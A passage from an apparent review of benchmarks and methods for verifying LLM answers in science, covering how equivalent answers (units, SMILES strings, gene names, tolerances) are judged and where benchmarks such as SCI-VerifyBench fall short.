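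| Reaction temperature of 80 °C | 353 K, 176 °F | "room temperature", "ice bath" |
| Yield of 85% | 0.85 | "quantitative yield", "trace product" |
| Ethanol as a solvent | EtOH, C2H5OH | "polar protic solvent", a 1:1 mixture with water |
| Acetic acid | ethanoic acid, CH3COOH | "sodium acetate form" |
| Give drug A, measure blood pressure, stop treatment | the same steps in a table | "Patient stabilized after drug A" |

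An ice bath holds a reaction near 0 °C, so a student who answered "ice bath" instead of 80 °C would get no credit. Acetic acid is the acid in vinegar, while sodium acetate is a salt made from it. In the clinical example, the original answer is a series of actions, and the rewrite adds a result that they don't guarantee.

The mathematics and physics prompts also list a truncated Taylor series, sin x ≈ x − x³/3!, as an equivalent form. The approximation is accurate only for small x. At x = 1 the two sides are 0.841 and 0.833, but at x = 3 they are 0.141 and −1.5. The shorter formula might be acceptable in a physics question about a pendulum with a small swing, but not in a question that asks for an exact expression.

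Another example substitutes x = cos θ into x² − 1 = 0. The result should be cos²θ − 1 = 0, but the prompt gives cos²θ − sin²θ = 0, which changes the solutions for x from ±1 to about ±0.707. The physics prompt for equations contains the same mistake. The prompt for numerical physics answers reuses the interval [0, 1] as its worked example, so it doesn't demonstrate a physical quantity.

The chemistry prompt for reaction products lists stereoisomers, salts and hydrates among the alternative forms. Stereoisomers have the same atoms and bonds but are arranged differently in space. They can have different effects in the body, and a question may require identifying which one a reaction produces. The RNA prompt allows a "near-optimal" structure instead of the lowest-energy one, although the two may have different base pairs.

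One likely cause of these faults is that each prompt requires exactly ten forms, and few answers have that many. A model can convert a temperature to kelvin and Fahrenheit and perhaps give it to another decimal place, but after that it can produce little except vague descriptions and wrong answers.

Some tasks have several correct answers. Many protein sequences can fold into nearly the same structure, so a sequence that differs from the reference may still be correct. Confirming this requires a structure prediction program or an experiment, because comparing the letters of the two sequences isn't enough. The prompt for protein sequences only tells the model to swap in similar amino acids.

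### One molecule, four candidate answers

Zheng and colleagues print one set of generated candidates for each domain. The physics candidates, 0.00716 m, 7160 μm and 7.16 × 10⁻³ m, are all equivalent to the original 7.16 mm, but the chemistry set is flawed.

The question gives a compound's systematic name and asks for its SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. In SMILES, C stands for carbon, N for nitrogen and F for fluorine, and hydrogen atoms are usually left out. Matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring. One molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, depending on which atom the writer starts from. For example, ethanol can be CCO or OCC.

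The reference answer is `CC1=NC(=CC(=N1)NC2=CC(=C(C=C2)F)F)NCC=C`, and there are four candidates:

| Candidate | What it is |
|---|---|
| N4-(3,4-difluorophenyl)-2-methyl-N6-prop-2-enylpyrimidine-4,6-diamine | the name given in the question |
| a name beginning "2-methyl-N6-(prop-2-en-1-yl)" | the same name with its parts rearranged |
| `CC1=NC(=CC(=N1)NC2=CC(=C(C=C2)F)F)NCC=C` | an exact copy of the reference |
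| a SMILES string beginning `C12N(C=C(N1)C)` | a different molecule |

Counting the letters in the full string rules out the fourth candidate, because strings with different atom counts can't describe the same molecule. The reference has 14 carbon, 4 nitrogen and 2 fluorine atoms, while the candidate has 15 carbon, 3 nitrogen and 2 fluorine atoms.

The first two candidates name the right compound but don't answer the question. A response that repeats the name from the question shows no ability to convert it. That leaves the third, which a simple text comparison would accept. The task seems to call for a valid SMILES string that looks different from the reference, but none of the four candidates is one. An example is `C=CCNc1cc(Nc2ccc(F)c(F)c2)nc(C)n1`, which starts from the other end of the molecule and uses lower-case letters for the atoms in aromatic rings. To accept it, a verifier has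 to work out the structure or use a chemistry program that converts both strings to a standard form.

The biology set has a similar fault. One question gives an RNA sequence and asks which of its bases pair up when it folds. Several candidate answers list the same 14 pairs, from bases 2 and 30 to bases 15 and 17, in different formats. In RNA, A normally pairs with U, and G with C or U. Nine of the 14 pairs break this rule (for example, bases 8 and 24 are both C), and the last pair has only one base between the partners, which is too few for the strand to fold back on itself. Although the candidates are equivalent, they probably don't describe how this RNA folds.

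### What the human labels can repair

An incorrect rewrite can still be a good test item, because a benchmark made up only of true equivalents couldn't catch lenient verifiers. Models filtered out the most obvious failures, and people labelled the rewrites that went into the benchmark. If the annotators marked the 15-carbon molecule as incorrect, it makes a good test item, because a lenient verifier might accept it.

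This defence depends on the labelling rule, which treats two answers as equivalent "if they can be transformed into each other". Applied with care, the rule excludes the worst cases. No conversion turns 80 °C into an ice bath. Truncating the series for sin x gives x − x³/6, but that expression doesn't determine sin x, so the rule excludes this pair too.

Under this rule, a systematic name copied from the question counts as a correct answer to a request for its SMILES, because chemists can convert one to the other and back. An expanded polynomial also counts as correct when the question asks for a factored one. The rule depends only on the two answers, not on what the question asked for, although VerifierBench already had a rule for questions that demand the simplest form. Even sodium acetate could pass if an annotator took "transformed" in a chemical sense, since adding a strong acid turns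 it into acetic acid.

The verifiers were instead prompted to work out from the question whether it requires an exact match or allows equivalent forms. A verifier that does this could reject the copied name and lose a point because the annotators followed a looser rule. Zheng and colleagues don't print the labels for their examples, so it isn't clear how the annotators treated such cases. They also don't specify the annotators' subjects, and someone with a physics degree may not notice an error in an RNA structure.

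Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence of label problems. They reviewed 80 cases in which their verifier still disagreed with the benchmark label, 20 each from SCI-VerifyBench, VerifierBench and the two sets by Yan and colleagues. They attributed 53 to annotation or ambiguity issues and 27 to verifier errors. They may have been lenient because they were judging their own system, and they give no separate count for SCI-VerifyBench. If the same proportion applied there, about 167 of the 252 items on which their verifier disagreed with the label would have a doubtful label or reference.

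### The models that chose the items and labelled the training data

The five models that judged the candidates were CompassVerifier-32B, GPT-oss-20B, Llama-3.3, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. All five were also tested on the benchmark and scored between 70.32% and 78.64%. As with VerifyBench-Hard, choosing items on which certain models disagree lowers those models' scores in particular. CompassVerifier-32B beats the 3B version by only 1.1 points on SCI-VerifyBench, compared with 7.5 points in the same researchers' test on VerifierBench. The researchers conclude from such results that model size matters little for verification, but the selection may have hidden part of the larger model's advantage.

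The SCI-Verifier models instead had an advantage, because their training set of about 14,000 examples came from the same pipeline as the benchmark, with the same question sources, rewriting prompts and labelling process. The training and test items don't overlap, but the models could still learn which kinds of rewrite tend to be labelled correct. Zheng and colleagues had 5,000 human-labelled items and put 2,500 in the benchmark, so at most 2,500 of the training examples can have human labels. The five models labelled the rest, and the researchers removed examples where the models strongly disagreed.

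This shared origin could explain much of SCI-Verifier's lead on the generated answers. It can't explain all of the model's performance, because SCI-Verifier-8B also does about as well as GPT-5 on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard, which other groups built.

### Does it help to reason before judging?

Most earlier trained verifiers, including xVerify, give a verdict straight away. Zheng and colleagues ran several models with two nearly identical prompts, one asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict and the other for the verdict alone. Asking for the analysis consistently raised accuracy on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard. This makes sense for long formulas, where a model may need to expand or factor an expression to tell whether it matches the reference.

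They therefore trained SCI-Verifier to reason briefly, in two stages. First, they had larger models analyze verification problems, and fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on the short, useful analyses. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts and penalizing long outputs. They balanced the correct and incorrect examples in this stage so that the model couldn't gain by favoring one verdict.

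A model trained on the same data without reasoning did substantially worse. Training on complete reasoning traces instead of short ones made the outputs much longer but no more accurate.

More reasoning does not always improve accuracy. Qwen3-235B-A22B writes about 42 times as much as GPT-oss-120B on SCI-VerifyBench and scores 5.5 points lower. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 76.96%, slightly below the ordinary version's 78.16%. *CoSineVerifier* reports that reasoning lowered the 7B CompassVerifier's accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench from 85.7% to 84.2% and left the 32B model's almost unchanged (85.3% and 85.5%). On VerifyBench-Hard, reasoning lowered both models' accuracy by more than two points. So a verifier seems to need training in this kind of reasoning, and prompting for it may not be enough.

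Tools may help more than longer reasoning. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, which can run Python code and convert units, scores 89.7% on SCI-VerifyBench, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's much larger o3. It writes an average of only 95 tokens across the three benchmarks in that comparison. The model used its tools poorly at first, but reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of its verdicts from 76.9% to 90.0% in cases where it called a tool. A tool can check whether 7160 μm equals 7.16 mm, but neither of the model's tools can determine whether a question about a molecule allows a name as the answer.

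### Later scores on the same benchmark

Other groups have since published much higher scores for several of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested. All figures are accuracies on SCI-VerifyBench, in percent:

| Verifier | Zheng and colleagues | *CoSineVerifier* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 70.32 | 85.0 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.44 | 82.0 | 83.64 |
| xVerify-8B | 75.16 | 78.1 | 80.16 |
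| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.00 | 85.3 | 86.24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.64 | 84.8 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.20 | 85.9 | – |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.28 | – | 86.28 |

All six remeasured models scored higher, by up to 14.7 points, which is far too much for chance. Prompts probably account for some of the difference. Zheng and colleagues found that switching to a version of xVerify's prompt raised GPT-oss-20B from 70.32% to 78.08% and CompassVerifier-32B from 78.00% to 81.00%, but changed SCI-Verifier-8B by less than a point. The groups may also have handled missing or unreadable verdicts differently. Xin found that rule-based checkers accepted from 0% to 100% of answers in scientific notation, depending on their configuration, and recommends always reporting the verifier's version and extraction settings.

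SCI-Verifier-8B leads CompassVerifier-32B by 8.3 points in the original table, but by only 0.04 points, or one item, in the newer comparison by Zhao and colleagues. That comparison reuses SCI-Verifier's original score, though, and a new measurement might be higher too.

The best result so far is 89.92%, from Zhao and colleagues' AutoVerifier, which combines GPT-5.4-Mini with code rules that can be checked by hand. The rules decided 897 of the 2,500 items and corrected 78 of the model's mistakes. The most valuable group of rules on SCI-VerifyBench was for detecting invalid or contradictory responses, not for handling units or formulas. Some of the benchmark's difficulty therefore has little to do with scientific equivalence.

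## Disciplines and equivalence forms that remain untested

Only two of the five benchmarks, Li and colleagues' VerifyBench and Zheng and colleagues' SCI-VerifyBench, have separate scores for physics, chemistry and biology. The other three contain some science, but their papers don't give counts by discipline.

| Benchmark | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
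| VAR (both test sets) | 4,279, with a little physics | unknown | unknown | unknown | 8,311 multiple-choice, short-answer and classification |
| VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | 1,480 | unknown | unknown | unknown | 1,520 general and logical reasoning |
| VerifierBench | 900 | part of 379 science items | part of 379 | part of 379 | 1,538 general reasoning and knowledge |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | 999 | 997 | 995 | 249 | none |
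| SCI-VerifyBench | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 general questions |

Mathematics has about 8,000 items altogether. In the two benchmarks with separate counts, physics and chemistry have about 1,500 items each and biology has about 750. For Li and colleagues, these totals use counts inferred from their scores rather than the published figure of about 1,000 per subject.

### Disciplines without a score

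None of the five benchmarks has a separate score for earth science, astronomy, materials science, medicine, engineering or statistics. SCI-VerifyBench has clinical questions but counts them as biology. Some questions from these fields come from general exam collections. Four of the benchmarks draw on MMLU-Pro, whose subjects include engineering and health, and VAR also uses MMLU, which has sections on astronomy, statistics and several branches of medicine. But both collections are multiple choice, so they rarely test whether a verifier can recognize the same answer written in two ways.

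Each of these fields has its own ways of writing one result in two forms. A verifier that does well in mathematics and chemistry may not recognize these pairs:

| Discipline | Two forms of one answer | What links them |
|---|---|---|
| Earth science | longitude 190° E; longitude 170° W | a full circle has 360° |
| Astronomy | a parallax of 0.1 arcseconds; a distance of 10 parsecs | distance in parsecs is 1 divided by parallax in arcseconds |
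| Materials science | the (100) and (010) planes of a cubic crystal | the symmetry of the crystal |
| Medicine | blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L; 99 mg/dL | the molar mass of glucose, 180 g/mol |
| Engineering | a gauge pressure of 2 bar; an absolute pressure of 3 bar | atmospheric pressure, about 1 bar |
| Statistics | a probability of 0.75; odds of 3 to 1 | odds are p / (1 − p) |

*SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 334 university-level problems in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, but it scores the models that answer the problems, not the verifiers that mark the answers.

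*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) includes a test of checkers for tasks with computed outputs, such as three-dimensional shapes. The checker wrongly rejected 6 of 24 valid shapes. All six had the right surface but a different mesh, the set of small flat pieces that approximates a surface. For example, a square can be split into two triangles along either diagonal, which gives different triangles but the same square. The error rate is very uncertain with only 24 cases, but the five benchmarks use written answers and don't cover this kind of equivalence.

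### A catalogue of equivalence forms

The next table sorts equivalence forms by how well the benchmarks cover them. "Tested" means at least one benchmark deliberately includes the form, with sound examples. "Partly" means a rule or prompt mentions the form, but the examples are few, faulty or accidental. "Untested" means the form appears in neither the annotation rules of Li and colleagues nor the prompts that Zheng and colleagues used to generate equivalent answers. Untested forms may appear by chance in a model's response.

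| Form | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged formula | (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 | Tested |
| Unit prefix | 7.16 mm and 7160 μm | Tested |
| Units linked by a physical constant | 13.6 eV and 1,312 kJ/mol | Untested |
| Unit system that changes the formula | Coulomb's law in SI and Gaussian units | Untested |
| Sign convention | work of 50 J and −50 J | Partly: VerifierBench has a rule for decreases |
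| Choice of zero | an energy level at −3.4 eV and at 10.2 eV | Untested |
| Approximation with limited validity | sin x and x − x³/6 | Partly: mostly without the limits |
| Chemical name and formula | sodium chloride and NaCl | Tested |
| Two SMILES strings | CCO and OCC | Partly: one prompt asks for them |
| Tautomers | 2-pyridone and 2-hydroxypyridine | Partly: the prompt sets no conditions |
| Salts and hydrates | sertraline and sertraline hydrochloride | Partly: the prompts set almost no conditions |
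| Stereochemistry | (R)-carvone and carvone | Partly: the prompts set no conditions |
| Technical and everyday terms | patella and kneecap | Partly: only where a model used them |
| Gene synonyms | HER2 and ERBB2 | Untested |
| Sequence numbering | Glu6Val and Glu7Val | Partly: one prompt mentions chain numbering |
| RNA structure notation | brackets and a list of pairs | Tested |
| Tolerance | 29.4 m/s and 30 m/s | Partly: VerifierBench excludes unclear cases |
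| Range | 85% and 80–90% | Partly: as an example in prompts |
| Error bars | 9.8 ± 0.1 and 9.81 ± 0.02 | Untested |

Even a "tested" form has no score of its own in SCI-VerifyBench.

### Physics: one energy in four units

It takes 13.6 electronvolts (eV) to remove the electron from a hydrogen atom. A chemist might give this energy in kilojoules per mole, and a spectroscopist in inverse centimetres. The conversions work like this:

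1. One electronvolt is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so 13.6 eV is 2.179 × 10⁻¹⁸ J.
2. A mole contains 6.022 × 10²³ atoms. Multiplying by this number gives 1.312 × 10⁶ J per mole, or 1,312 kJ/mol.
3. A photon with this energy has a wavelength λ given by E = hc/λ, where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. Dividing the energy by hc (1.986 × 10⁻²³ J·cm) gives 1/λ, which is about 109,700 cm⁻¹.

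Only the first step is a plain change of unit. A kilojoule per mole measures energy per amount of substance, and an inverse centimetre isn't a unit of energy. A strict unit library rejects both conversions unless someone supplies the physical relation. The physics prompts of Zheng and colleagues call for simpler conversions, such as 1 km to 1,000 m.

The number of digits matters too. With more exact constants, 13.6 eV converts to 109,691 cm⁻¹, which looks far more precise than 13.6 eV. A response that gives the measured value, 109,679 cm⁻¹, is better than the reference, but a verifier that requires equality to the nearest whole number would reject it. To three significant figures, both are 1.10 × 10⁵ cm⁻¹. Three figures are enough for most courses but not for spectroscopists, who can measure differences much smaller than the 12 cm⁻¹ between these values.

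Hydrogen also shows how an answer can depend on the choice of zero. Physicists usually set the energy to zero when the electron and proton are far apart, which puts the lowest level at −13.6 eV and the next at −3.4 eV. If the lowest level is set to zero instead, the next is at 10.2 eV. So −3.4 eV and 10.2 eV can both be correct, but unit conversion can't turn one into the other. A verifier has to recognize that the question leaves the zero open, then add 13.6 eV to the first value before comparing them.

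Sign conventions can also make equivalent answers look different. If a gas does 50 J of work as it expands, many physics textbooks write W = 50 J, while many chemistry textbooks write W = −50 J because they define W as the work done on the gas. Unit systems can change a formula too. Coulomb's law for the force between two charges is F = q₁q₂/(4πε₀r²) in SI units but F = q₁q₂/r² in the older Gaussian units. A symbolic algebra program would report that these differ.

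Some formulas are interchangeable only under certain conditions. A particle's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At low speeds, this is nearly equal to ½mv². At a tenth of the speed of light, ½mv² is less than 1% too low, but at 80% of the speed of light it gives 0.32mc² instead of 0.67mc². A verifier can judge whether ½mv² is acceptable only if the question or the response indicates the speed.

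Responses often leave out the conditions under which a method applies. Some of the problems by Su and colleagues require the model to check explicitly that its method applies, and the best of 15 models did this in only 32.7% of those problems. On a similar requirement for units, the best model passed 45.8% of the time. The grading was strict, since two judge models each had to find the evidence in the response.

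### Chemistry: CCO, OCC and COC

CCO and OCC are both SMILES strings for ethanol, CH₃–CH₂–OH. (Carbon forms four bonds and oxygen two, and hydrogen fills any that are left.) COC uses the same three letters, but the oxygen is between the carbons, so it represents dimethyl ether, CH₃–O–CH₃, which is a gas at room temperature.

| Test | CCO against OCC | CCO against COC |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | rejects | rejects |
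| Same molecular formula (C₂H₆O) | accepts | accepts |
| Same canonical SMILES | accepts | rejects |

Only the last test gives the right result both times. RDKit, a free chemistry library, can perform it. RDKit reads each string as a network of atoms and bonds, ranks the atoms by their position in the network, and uses the ranking to write a standard string. CCO and OCC both become CCO, while COC stays COC. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a chemistry benchmark for LLMs, marks structure answers this way and uses an LLM judge for short written answers.

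The canonical string shows whether two SMILES strings describe the same structure. However, chemists sometimes accept two different structures as the same answer, and whether they do depends on the question:

- Tautomers are forms of a compound that turn into each other when a hydrogen atom moves and the double bonds shift. 2-pyridone and 2-hydroxypyridine are an example. Either name will do for someone ordering the chemical, but if the question is which form dominates in water, only 2-pyridone is right.
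- Sertraline, an antidepressant, is usually sold as its hydrochloride salt. The two names are interchangeable if the question asks which drug a patient takes. If it asks for the molar mass, they aren't, because sertraline has 306 g/mol and the salt 343.
- The two mirror-image forms of carvone smell different, one of spearmint and the other of caraway. "Carvone" is a complete answer to some questions, but not to one about which form smells of spearmint.

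RDKit can convert tautomers to one chosen form, remove the salt part or ignore stereochemistry, but someone has to decide when it should.

### LLMs and the names of molecules

A model-based verifier without RDKit has to rely on what it learned in training. In *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) tested this knowledge on 896 approved drugs, each with a common name, a systematic name and a SMILES string. In one test, which is very close to a verifier's job, they gave models a SMILES string and a common name and asked whether both referred to the same molecule. When the name belonged to a different but similar molecule, the models detected the mismatch only 17.5% to 43.1% of the time. A verifier this weak would accept most wrong answers that resemble the reference molecule. When the models had to choose between two names, they were right 56.4% to 73.9% of the time, compared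 with 50% for guessing.

A model may recall a fact from one representation of a molecule but not from another. The models correctly stated what a drug treats in 22.5% to 43.5% of cases when given its common name, but in at most 3.7% when given its SMILES string. When Saadi and Wang paired one molecule's SMILES string with another's name and asked which molecule it was, the models usually went by the name. A verifier given a familiar name with the wrong structure might also go by the name.

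These were older open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They are still relevant because two of them were from the Qwen2.5 series, which CompassVerifier is built on. Training as a verifier may have reduced the weakness, but neither VerifierBench nor its error patterns would show whether it did.

Newer models do better with pairs of SMILES strings. *From Answers to States* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 judged SMILES equivalence correctly 90.7% of the time, DeepSeek-V4 73.0% and Qwen3.5 Plus 71.7%. The models also had to write out intermediate steps in a fixed format, and a program checked the steps. Fewer than a quarter of the responses from these three models passed all the checks, so many correct verdicts came with faulty steps.

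Converting a name is harder than recognizing it. The ten models that Hu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, converted common names into systematic names with 44.5% to 78.8% accuracy, and into SMILES with 29.4% to 56.6%. The test had only 50 questions, some of them on other skills. Hu and colleagues note that people with databases or chemistry software can answer nearly all of them correctly. Later models will probably do better, but a free program can compare two SMILES strings exactly, so there is little reason to rely on a model's memory for that.

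### Biology: names, positions and folds

HER2 and ERBB2 are names for the same human gene, and a database of gene names can match them. But some synonyms are ambiguous. Researchers have used "MLL2" for two genes, now called KMT2B and KMT2D, so a verifier needs context to know which one a response refers to. An annotator could apply Li and colleagues' rule on technical and everyday terms to gene names, but the rule doesn't mention genes.

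The same mutation can have two names, depending on how amino acids are numbered. The mutation behind sickle-cell disease replaces glutamic acid with valine in a protein that helps carry oxygen. Older papers call it Glu6Val. The current convention also counts the first amino acid, which the cell later removes, and gives Glu7Val. A verifier that compares the numbers would reject an answer that used one name if the reference solution used the other. But in another protein with glutamic acid at both positions 6 and 7, Glu6Val and Glu7Val could be separate mutations.

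RNA structures are easier because their notations are exact. In bracket notation, (((...))) describes nine bases in which the first three pair with the last three, from the outside in. A short program can turn this into the list (1,9), (2,8), (3,7) and compare it with a response in another format. The same program would reject the "near-optimal" structure in the RNA prompt by Zheng and colleagues, (((..).)), where base 3 pairs with base 6 instead of base 7.

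### Why a tolerance is not an equivalence relation

In mathematics, an equivalence relation has three properties: everything matches itself; if a matches b, then b matches a; and if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. Matching by exact unit conversion has all three, but matching within a tolerance does not.

Suppose a verifier allows a difference of 5%. It accepts 1.04 when the reference is 1.00, and 1.08 when the reference is 1.04, but it rejects 1.08 when the reference is 1.00. So the third property fails. The second also fails if the verifier calculates the percentage from the reference. With a reference of 1.00 it accepts 0.95, but with a reference of 0.95 it rejects 1.00, which is 5.3% higher.

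When answers only have to match approximately, two responses can both match the reference without matching each other, as 0.96 and 1.04 may when the reference is 1.00. If a model repeatedly rewrites an answer approximately, small differences can add up until the last version is wrong, even though each step was acceptable.

Converting both answers to a standard form, the method that works for SMILES, doesn't work here either. The obvious standard form for a number is a rounded one, but rounding to one decimal place makes 0.96 and 1.04 match, since both become 1.0, while 1.04 and 1.06, which are much closer together, become 1.0 and 1.1.

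The right tolerance also depends on what the number measures. One checker in the audit by Xin accepts 10,001 for 10,000, which would usually be fine for a length in metres but is wrong for the number of ways to arrange a set of objects. A percentage tolerance can be misleading on a logarithmic scale. Five percent of a pH of 7.0 is 0.35, which is a factor of 2.2 in hydrogen ion concentration.

Ranges add another complication because they can match in one direction only. If a reaction's yield is 85%, it is between 80% and 90%, but someone who knows only the range can't recover the 85%. The yield is also between 0% and 100%, but that range is uninformative. One of the prompts by Zheng and colleagues gives both "80–90%" and "yield > 80%" as equivalents of 85%, with no limit on how wide a range may be.

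Answers with error bars need a different test. Suppose the reference for gravitational acceleration is 9.81 ± 0.02 m/s² and the response is 9.8 ± 0.1. The usual method is to divide the difference, 0.01, by the combined uncertainty, √(0.02² + 0.1²) = 0.102, which gives about 0.1, so the two values agree well. But a response of 9 ± 5 also passes, with a result of 0.16, although it is almost useless as a measurement. A verifier would have to check the size of the uncertainty as well as the agreement.

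### What programs can settle

Programs can settle many of these questions exactly, as long as someone has already decided what should count as the same:

| Program | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic algebra | whether x² + 2x + 1 equals (x + 1)² | whether v₀ and u both stand for the starting speed |
| Unit library | whether 3 hours is 180 minutes | which unit a response meant if it gives none |
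| RDKit | whether CCO and OCC are one structure | whether a tautomer or a salt is acceptable |
| RNA notation parser | whether brackets and a list give the same pairs | whether a slightly different fold is acceptable |

Symbolic algebra has limits even in pure mathematics. For example, √(x²) equals x only if x isn't negative, which is safe to assume if x is a mass but not if it is a coordinate. Richardson's theorem, from 1968, shows that no program can decide in every case whether two formulas built from common functions are equal. Checkers can instead compare the formulas at several values of x, which quickly exposes most false matches but doesn't prove equality.

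A unit library can also give the wrong result if the user doesn't specify the kind of quantity. A temperature of 10 °C converts to 283.15 K, but a temperature rise of 10 °C converts to 10 K. Both are written "10 °C", and only the question shows which one applies.

Zhao and colleagues handle this dependence on the question by letting their rules abstain. Each rule in AutoVerifier has a condition for when it applies, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or no verdict. If every rule abstains, a language model decides. The system drafts new rules from errors that recur in a collection of 5,000 examples. It rejects a new rule if the rule fails on counterexamples, which look similar but differ in something like the unit or an endpoint of an interval, or if it introduces any new error on the 5,000 examples. This makes the rules conservative, but a rule for a form can emerge only if the collection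 contains that form, so a collection without gene names won't lead to a rule about them.

### An audit with guaranteed equivalents

Rule-based checkers often fail even when a program could determine whether two answers are equivalent. The clearest evidence is Xin's audit, cited in Gupta and Joshi's survey, in which four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. Instead of using human labels, Xin wrote 43 transformations and applied them to reference answers. Some, such as adding a full stop, can't change the meaning. Others, such as adding 1, always change it, so any acceptance is an error. For a third group, which includes adding a unit, the correct verdict depends on what the checker is supposed to handle, and Xin reported those results separately.

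The four acceptance rates aren't fully comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on forms it's supposed to handle. The number of rewrites per checker therefore ranged from 22,953 to 31,266. Results by form are more informative. Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX, rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets but none of the unreduced fractions. Another checker, which combines numerical and symbolic comparison, crashed on all of those fractions. A third, which only cleans up the text before comparing it, rejected 25.4% of conversions between fractions and decimals.

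The audit covers only mathematical answers. Three checkers have results for answers to which Xin added a unit, and two of them accepted every such answer. One of the two was Math-Verify, which deletes units, so its result doesn't show that it can convert them.

Sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the collections that Xin used, so Xin had to construct 2,000 answers to test such forms properly. Rare forms in science probably need to be constructed too, because a benchmark built only from answers that models happen to write will contain too few of them to measure anything. Xin's method could fill some of these gaps with little effort. A unit library can turn 3 hours into 180 minutes, and RDKit can write one molecule as many different SMILES strings, all guaranteed to be equivalent. Changing "hours" to "minutes" but keeping the 3 would produce an answer that is guaranteed to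 be wrong. People would still need to label answers that differ in sign convention or tautomer, because whether those answers are correct depends on the question.

### Verifiers that call tools

Another approach is to let the verifier call the programs itself. The tool-using model in *CoSineVerifier* takes the question, reference and response as input. It then either gives a verdict immediately or first calls one of its two tools, a Python interpreter or a unit converter, and gives a verdict after receiving the output.

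Training took two stages. The model first learned from 29,339 examples of successful tool use. Without this stage, it often got stuck calling tools over and over. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards that favored tool use:

| | Used a tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

The model therefore gained half a point for calling a tool even when it didn't need one.

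The tool-using verifier in *CoSineVerifier* scored 89.7% on SCI-VerifyBench, 3.8 points higher than a model of the same size that gives its verdict directly. The tools may account for only part of that difference, because the two models also had different starting points and training. It is also uncertain whether using the verifier to provide training rewards would bring gains in science, since *CoSineVerifier* reports that test only for competition mathematics.

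Part of the case for these tools is an analysis of 63,374 responses on which verifiers disagreed. A language model sorted the errors into 15 types, and the largest was "calculation inaccuracy", at 25.1%. But the paper defines this type as a final value that is "mathematically incorrect", which seems to describe a mistake in the response rather than in the verifier's arithmetic. If so, the figure doesn't show that verifiers fail because they can't calculate. None of the 15 types covers units or alternative names. The unit converter is the only tool built for a specific scientific form, although a Python interpreter could call RDKit if someone installed it.

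## What a verifier's reported accuracy says about scientific use

xVerify-8B judges more than 95% of the responses in VAR correctly, but only 55.6% of the physics responses in SCI-VerifyBench. It would be easy to conclude that the verifier is good at everyday answers and bad at science. But the benchmarks differ in much more than their subjects, and most of the gap has other causes.

### Two verifiers on the same benchmarks

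The table shows results for xVerify-8B (some papers list it as xVerify-8B-I) and CompassVerifier-32B across the benchmarks. All figures are percentages. The "constant verdict" column gives the accuracy of a program that always returns the more common verdict.

| Test set | Responses that are correct | Constant verdict | xVerify-8B | CompassVerifier-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | unknown | unknown | above 95 | – |
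| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | 52.3 | 52.3 | 90.0 | – |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 29.1 | 70.9 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| VerifierBench | 38.8 | 61.2 | 78.0 | 89.9 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | about half | about 50 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| SCI-VerifyBench, physics only | unknown | unknown | 55.6 | 67.6 |

The VAR figure comes from Chen and colleagues, and the figures for the three VerifyBench sets come from the groups that built them. Zheng and colleagues measured the figures in the last three rows.

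Some differences between papers' scores come only from how they average. Liu and colleagues give xVerify-8B 80.8% on VerifierBench, rather than 78.0%, because they weight four categories equally. Weighting the categories by size lowers their result to 78.7%. The same calculation lowers CompassVerifier-32B's score from 90.8% to 89.9%, exactly what Zheng and colleagues measured. Zhao and colleagues list the equal-weight scores next to an AutoVerifier score that counts every item equally. If every item counts equally for both verifiers, AutoVerifier's lead over CompassVerifier-32B on VerifierBench is about 3.2 points, not 2.3.

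The low scores on SCI-VerifyBench are less certain than they look. With the later figures from Zhao and colleagues (80.2% and 86.2%), xVerify-8B scores slightly higher on SCI-VerifyBench than on VerifierBench, and CompassVerifier-32B's score drops by less than 4 points instead of 12.

### Multiple choice hides much of the difficulty

Both verifiers are very good at multiple choice and worse at everything else. The "other" columns below combine the published scores for the remaining answer types, weighted by the number of items:

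| Test set | xVerify-8B: multiple choice | xVerify-8B: other | CompassVerifier-32B: multiple choice | CompassVerifier-32B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.8 | 91.1 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 93.5 | 75.3 | 95.6 | 82.1 |
| VerifierBench | 92.6 | 72.4 | 96.2 | 87.3 |

Excluding multiple-choice questions, xVerify-8B's accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard is 75.3%, almost the same as its 75.2% on SCI-VerifyBench. Its accuracy can therefore be this low even on a set with little science. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets have different shares of correct responses and SCI-VerifyBench takes some questions from a multiple-choice collection. For questions with free-form answers, VerifyBench-Hard's scores for numbers (69.0% for xVerify-8B) and expressions (76.1%) are a better guide than its overall score.

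### Discipline, class balance and item selection

The subject being physics doesn't explain the 55.6%. xVerify-8B correctly judges about 92.6% of the physics responses in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. On VerifierBench, it scores highest in science (88.7%) and lowest in mathematics (64.3%).

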